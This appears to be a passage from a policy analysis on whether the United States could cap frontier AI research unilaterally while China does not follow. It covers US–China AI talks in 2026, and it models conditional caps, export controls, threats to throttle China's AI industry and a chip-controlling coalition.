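Chinese commentators made the objection more explicit. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial and published criticism from three Chinese researchers and observers. One of them, Xiang Ligang, argued that Amodei admitted needing China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. These views may be close to the government's, but they do not commit it to anything.

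Lizzi Lee, of the US-based Asia Society Policy Institute, asked Castillo and Chan what Chinese cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington sought it while restricting China's access to frontier compute. The four Cold War cases don't quite answer this. Bush did not ask Moscow to withdraw its weapons while trying to cut off its supply of the materials to make them.

The timing made a friendly answer even less likely. A few days before the essay, the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation as groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation. The September replies therefore show that Beijing disliked the package as a whole, but not how it would respond to a cap on American labs alone.

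Chinese officials seem to take some of the danger seriously. Castillo and Chan mention an article in which the head of the Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. "Security risks" can include cyberattacks, leaks and political threats as well as loss of control, so his call does not establish that Beijing fears the catastrophe that worries Amodei.

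### Talks between the two governments

The US and Chinese governments were already discussing AI when the argument over the essay began. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges during economic and trade consultations shortly before Xi Jinping visited Washington.

At the White House on 24 September, Xi sounded more willing than Trump to accept limits. According to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), Xi spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", while Trump had written earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The newspaper describes their comments as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

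The visit produced a regular dialogue on AI between the United States and China and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Both describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the countries agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

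Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail on 10 November. He expects the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The article also says that when Trump agreed to the alert channel, he was reluctant to add guardrails that might weaken American leadership. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

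After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, their governments emphasised different things. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent announced an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military agreement. It says Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It does not make clear whether the round of dialogue promised for November took place.

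A rule about military decisions would not slow research even if both sides kept it. A state could keep an officer in charge of every strike while training more powerful models as fast as possible. Bessent said that American labs needed to maintain their lead and that the competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes the leaders left unresolved.

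The talks could still make later restraint easier. In 1958 the Geneva experts agreed on how to detect nuclear explosions before either government had agreed to a lasting halt, and Eisenhower made his offer the day after they finished. An exchange on how to test AI models might similarly give American and Chinese officials a common way to judge which are dangerous. But they would not learn from it how much research the other side was doing, which they would need to know to check a compute cap.

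### What calls and company pauses can show

A company executive gives up nothing by calling for a slowdown. Beijing could reasonably wait to see whether the American government agreed, and in September Trump said publicly that he did not. Even after the Soviet Union had halted nuclear testing, Eisenhower took almost five months to respond. China's failure to offer restraint is therefore weak evidence that it would ignore a binding American cap.

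A company pause is slightly more informative, because the company loses research time. But OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were short and followed its own containment failures, so a Chinese lab could see them as repairs. OpenAI's American competitors also kept working, so a Chinese lab that stopped would have fallen further behind them. And a pause of a few weeks is too short to reveal a change in Chinese research, since months can pass between major models.

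Pauses show that a frontier lab can stop some of its work and start again, but not that a government would keep such a limit in place while a foreign rival caught up. China would have to believe that the government would do this before matching a cap. Better evidence of matching would be a Chinese limit on research compute, or a Chinese developer postponing a large training run and letting outsiders confirm the delay. Neither had appeared in public by early December 2026.

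## Which cap designs lose least if the other side does not follow?

A government that expects its rival not to follow should limit research without giving up its chips, lift the limit if the rival speeds up, and restrict the rival's supply of chips. These measures can work together, though restricting the rival's chips may make it less willing to adopt a cap of its own. A government that wants to do more to change the rival's decision could threaten its AI industry or form a coalition that controls advanced chips.

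| Design | Home effort | Foreign effort | Rival's incentive to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cap | Low only while the rival holds back | Low if the rival believes the threat to lift the cap | Strong if the rival expects a quick response |
| Cap on research compute only | Low, but quick to restore | Free to rise | Weak unless the cap is also conditional |
| Cap with export controls | Low | Limited by the supply of chips | Weak, and perhaps weaker than without controls |
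| Threat of throttling | Falls only if there is a deal | Falls if there is a deal or the threat is carried out | Depends on how much the threat would hurt |
| Coalition | Very low for all members | Limited by the supply of chips outside the coalition | Access to chips and trade |

### A cap that depends on the rival

The AI Futures Project proposes a ceiling on risk that would depend on China's actions. The US government would start with a level of risk that it could achieve alone, tighten the ceiling if China regulated its own labs in a similar way, and relax it if China accelerated. The group estimates, for illustration, that a ceiling could lower the chance of an AI takeover from 75 to about 40 per cent while the United States stayed ahead.

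The same condition could apply to a compute cap. In the lottery example with three home firms and one foreign firm, suppose the home government will hold each of its firms to 0.10 only if the foreign government does the same.

| Rule | Home effort | Foreign effort | Home chance of winning | Foreign firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.563 | 0.188 | 75% | 0.063 |
| Cap on home firms, foreign firm free to respond | 0.300 | 0.248 | 55% | 0.205 |
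| Cap on home firms, foreign effort unchanged | 0.300 | 0.188 | 62% | 0.197 |
| Same cap on all four firms | 0.300 | 0.100 | 75% | 0.150 |

If the home cap is unconditional, the foreign firm earns 0.205 by racing and 0.150 under a matching cap, so its government has no commercial reason to match. If the home cap is conditional, refusing to match brings back the uncapped contest, in which the foreign firm earns only 0.063, so matching is better. A national prize would not change this, because the foreign country wins 25 per cent of the time whether both sides have a cap or neither does.

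A weaker condition might also work, with the home government keeping its cap as long as the foreign firm did not speed up. By speeding up, the firm would gain less than 0.01 while the cap lasted, but it would lose about 0.13 once the home firms returned to full speed. If the threat to lift the cap worked, the home country would keep a 62 per cent chance of winning. The threat is less reliable in a contest like an all-pay auction, where a small burst of extra effort could win the whole prize before the home government reacted.

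To carry out the threat, the home government must be able to tell when foreign research is speeding up. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests comparing chipmakers' production and sales records with the compute that each country declares, then checking satellite images and electricity use. In a summary of an interview about Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed US–China agreement, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare.

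These methods reveal how much compute a country has, but not how the country uses it. AI Frontiers therefore proposes letting American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. This would expose trade secrets, but AI Frontiers argues that states can already steal many of them. It expects China would have a strong incentive to agree if AI had become seriously destabilising and the United States slowed down first and offered mutual inspections.

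Without such access, the United States would have to rely on intelligence and on the models that Chinese companies release. If it reacted to every impressive release, it might lift the cap even though Chinese research had not accelerated, but if it waited for proof, it might miss a secret project.

The home government also needs time to respond. Gan defines the response window as the time a follower needs to catch up, minus the delay before the leader acts. In his model, if a government took six months to lift its cap after a two-year pause, the follower would already have caught up. A follower that started six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, even at the start of the pause. Congress could save time by writing the conditions for lifting a cap into the original law.

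Gan also finds that when the follower keeps racing, a risk ceiling lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the chance that somebody does. The ceiling slows the leader most near the end of the takeoff, when the follower can catch up with a very capable and dangerous model. Requiring a minimum share of compute for customers spreads the delay more evenly.

The AI Futures Project considers this even spread a disadvantage because it wants most of the extra time to come late, when more capable AI can help with safety research. That preference makes sense if China slows down too, but otherwise the United States would have to detect the acceleration and relax the ceiling during the most dangerous part of the takeoff. A cap on research compute depends less on that timing.

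### Limiting research without giving up chips

Home firms under a cap on research compute keep their chips, so they can quickly return those chips to research when the cap ends. A company that raised the research share of its compute from 15 per cent back to 64 per cent would roughly double its research speed. A cap on total chips would be harder to reverse, because companies would first have to buy more chips and build data centres.

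The rule needs supporting restrictions. The AI Futures Project warns that a company could have an outside customer generate training data and send it back, or could train on its own records of customer use. The project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. It notes that even under a complete pause, companies could prepare by generating data in advance, and their employees could keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently.

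This design does nothing to stop foreign effort from rising. It also risks a sudden surge when the cap ends, because companies would have many more chips to move into research than when the cap began. The AI Futures Project compares this unused research capacity to "dry tinder".

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates how quickly AI could advance if a pause collapsed. Plan A would pause improvements in AI software from about 2030 while compute kept growing, roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year might take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion might take less than a day.

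A short national cap would leave much less unused compute to speed up a later takeoff. If compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, it would quadruple during a one-year cap. By the same rule of thumb, a takeoff after the cap would be about 2.6 times as fast and would last about seven months instead of 18. That is still a large reduction for a policy meant to give people more time.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that a pause can reduce risk even if progress is faster afterward and nobody learns anything from the pause. The lab keeps its current model longer but spends less time with each of the more dangerous models that follow. In the baseline example, a pause reduces total risk if it starts before month 12.8 of the takeoff and increases it if it starts later. This result assumes that the danger from training stronger models rises in proportion to the speed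 of progress. If it rises more than proportionally, even an early pause could make the takeoff more dangerous.

A government could reduce the surge by raising the permitted research share in steps, provided no rival was about to overtake. Forethought's alternative is to stop hardware from growing and let software improve slowly. It leans towards this as a starting point because a country can add chips later more easily than it can persuade companies to destroy them. But Forethought has an international agreement in mind. A country that froze its hardware alone would give up the spare chips it might need to catch up, so it has to accept some danger of a surge to keep the option of speeding up again.

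Another objection is that the cap might not slow research enough. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimated how many of a set of past algorithmic advances developers could still have discovered under various limits on training runs or hardware. It concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Caps 10 to 100 times lower than the compute used to train frontier models in 2025 might slow it.

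But discovering a better algorithm takes less compute than using it to train a frontier model. A limit on a company's total research compute also restricts how many experiments it can run and how many AI researchers it can put to work, so progress might slow even though individual discoveries continued. Those discoveries would still add to the surge when the cap ended, because home firms could start using them all at once.

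### Adding export controls

Export controls can limit how much a foreign firm gains from a home cap. If the controls keep foreign effort at 0.1875, then under a cap of 0.10 per home firm the home country's chance of winning is 0.300/(0.300 + 0.1875), or about 62 per cent, instead of 55 per cent. Total effort falls by 35 per cent instead of 27 per cent, so the race also becomes less dangerous.

The difference can decide whether the cap is worthwhile. Suppose again that the national prize is as large as the private one and that each unit of effort causes harm worth 0.75. The cap alone barely raises the state's payoff, from 0.375 to 0.385, but with export controls the payoff rises to 0.565. Without a cap, controls that only kept foreign effort at its original level would change nothing, because the foreign firm would not want to do more. To preserve the original 75 per cent chance of winning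 under the cap, controls would have to cut foreign effort almost in half, to 0.10.

Amodei wants the United States to combine the two policies by seeking coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement of the controls would double the US advantage in compute in 2027. However, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* concludes that hardware controls are unlikely to slow a rival's algorithmic progress. A foreign firm could therefore make up for some of its missing chips with better software.

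In the lottery example, controls protect the home country if the other government refuses to match its cap, but they give that government little reason to match. They lower the foreign firm's profit from racing against a capped home country from 0.205 to 0.197, which is still above the 0.150 it would earn under a matching cap.

They may also make the other side more likely to refuse, by making the home cap look like part of a plan to stay ahead. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) attributes Beijing's rejection of a slowdown partly to fierce opposition to American containment of China's economy. Stan reports criticism of Amodei by Chinese researchers, one of whom, Liu Shaoshan, argues that once people describe AI as decisive for national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". A government that thought this way would find it harder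 to accept limits on its own companies.

Controls also encourage China to make its own chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that tighter controls would speed this up and that the United States would lose a chance to keep China dependent on American technology. If Huang was right, controls might hold down foreign effort during a short cap but allow it to rise further during a long one.

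China reacted cautiously to the new US chip restrictions of November 2026, which give the commerce secretary wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards (Wang, 2026, *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*). Beijing promised "necessary measures" (Stan, 2026, *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*), but then extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony while it waited to see how strictly Washington would enforce the new rules (The Straits Times, 2026, *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*).

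Controls did not immediately end cooperation on trade, though trade is different from limits on AI research. Leicht and Singer think China's opposition to a slowdown may not last if Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

A less hostile version would adjust exports to keep a fixed US advantage rather than the largest possible one. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes tying the quality of exported chips to that of the chips China can make itself. It adds that quantity matters, since Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200 chips. A steady ratio would make it easier to choose a cap that did not become too tight as China's supply grew, but it would also keep China at a fixed disadvantage.

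### Threatening to throttle China's AI industry

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to obtain a mutual deal. The obvious way to throttle China's AI industry would be to cut off more of the chips and chipmaking equipment it needs.

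The lottery example shows why a country that is behind might refuse to match a cap. Suppose China has one firm against three American ones but expects to have three equally strong firms if the race continues, and that the national prize is as large as the private one. The future race is then worth 0.58 to China, while a deal that left it with one firm and capped all four firms at 0.10 would be worth only 0.40. China would refuse the deal, even though it saved money, because accepting would mean giving up its chance to catch up.

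If throttling could keep China at one firm, however, continuing the race would be worth only 0.31 to it, and it would accept the deal. The United States could also offer an equal deal, with three firms in each country capped at 0.10. That would be worth 0.70 to each country, compared with 0.58 from racing on equal terms. If parity is coming anyway, both countries are better off agreeing to it early. Threats are useful to the United States mainly if it can prevent parity and wants better than equal terms.

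Under this design, the United States loses little ground in the AI race if China refuses, because the United States does not have to cap its own firms before there is a deal. But without a deal, American research does not slow down either.

China could respond to throttling by restricting critical minerals, and it might treat a threat to throttle as proof that pacing is a form of containment. The threat would also be hard to believe if American companies stood to lose a lot of business. According to AI Frontiers, the chip supply chain is so fragile that either country could disrupt it through export controls or sabotage. The United States therefore could not count on being the only one able to make such threats.

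The case for pressure is that talks without it have achieved little. A May 2026 opinion column in Townhall argued that the first US–China dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in 2024, produced nothing because there was no leverage, and that this had changed. But the column based its hope for cooperation on a shared threat, and it proposed a joint statement and a designated official on each side, which would be much easier to agree on than research limits.

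The threat also works only if China can avoid it by agreeing to a deal. If the United States planned to keep every export control whatever China did, they would give Beijing no reason to accept one. A government that wants to use export controls to bargain for restraint must be willing to lift some of them, which conflicts with Amodei's policy of keeping them in place.

### A coalition that controls the chips

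MIRI is a research institute that thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. Its technical governance team proposes a coalition of countries that would halt work towards superintelligence, gather their AI chips in monitored data centres, and deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the coalition. MIRI does not expect a unilateral halt to be enough, because the country in second place would catch up and keep going.

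The chip industry gives such a coalition unusual power. American companies design most advanced AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on chips. Korean and American companies dominate the memory market. The existing chips in a country outside the coalition would also wear out or become obsolete.

Members would get access to the coalition's compute for approved uses, and poorer countries could get technical and financial help. Outsiders would face trade restrictions, including bans on selling their AI services to members. A country that left would have 12 months to help neutralise its large chip clusters. This would make it harder for a country to join, build up its chips, and then leave to race.

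A coalition helps even if one major rival stays out. In the lottery example with three home firms and two foreign ones, a cap of 0.10 on the home firms alone lowers the home country's chance of winning from 60 to 42 per cent. If one of the foreign firms accepts the same cap, that chance rises to 47 per cent. If export controls also keep the other foreign firm at its original effort of 0.16, the chance rises to 54 per cent, and total effort is 30 per cent lower than without any caps.

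Without China, the coalition would be much weaker than MIRI intends. MIRI considers it virtually impossible for an outsider to produce the most advanced AI hardware, but this assumes that China, the United States and their close allies all belong. China already has millions of AI chips and a growing industry of its own. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, with government support where the law requires it, and that democratic governments also attempt to coordinate with authoritarian ones. A coalition of democracies alone would be easier to form, but it would exclude China, the most important rival.

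MIRI also accepts that outsiders could keep improving their algorithms until they needed far fewer chips. It argues that a country with little compute would need many years to do this, and that members could ban their citizens and companies from helping. This argument is less convincing for China, which has both chips and experienced researchers.

If a country outside the coalition moved towards superintelligence, the members could escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to disabling or seizing its hardware. Plan A includes a related threat, under which the United States and China would destroy each other's data centres if either broke the agreement. Forethought doubts that governments would carry this out, because the country that had kept the agreement would have to accept enormous economic losses and might prefer to join the race. Coalition members might not lose their own data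 centres, but they would have to be willing to attack a nuclear power's.
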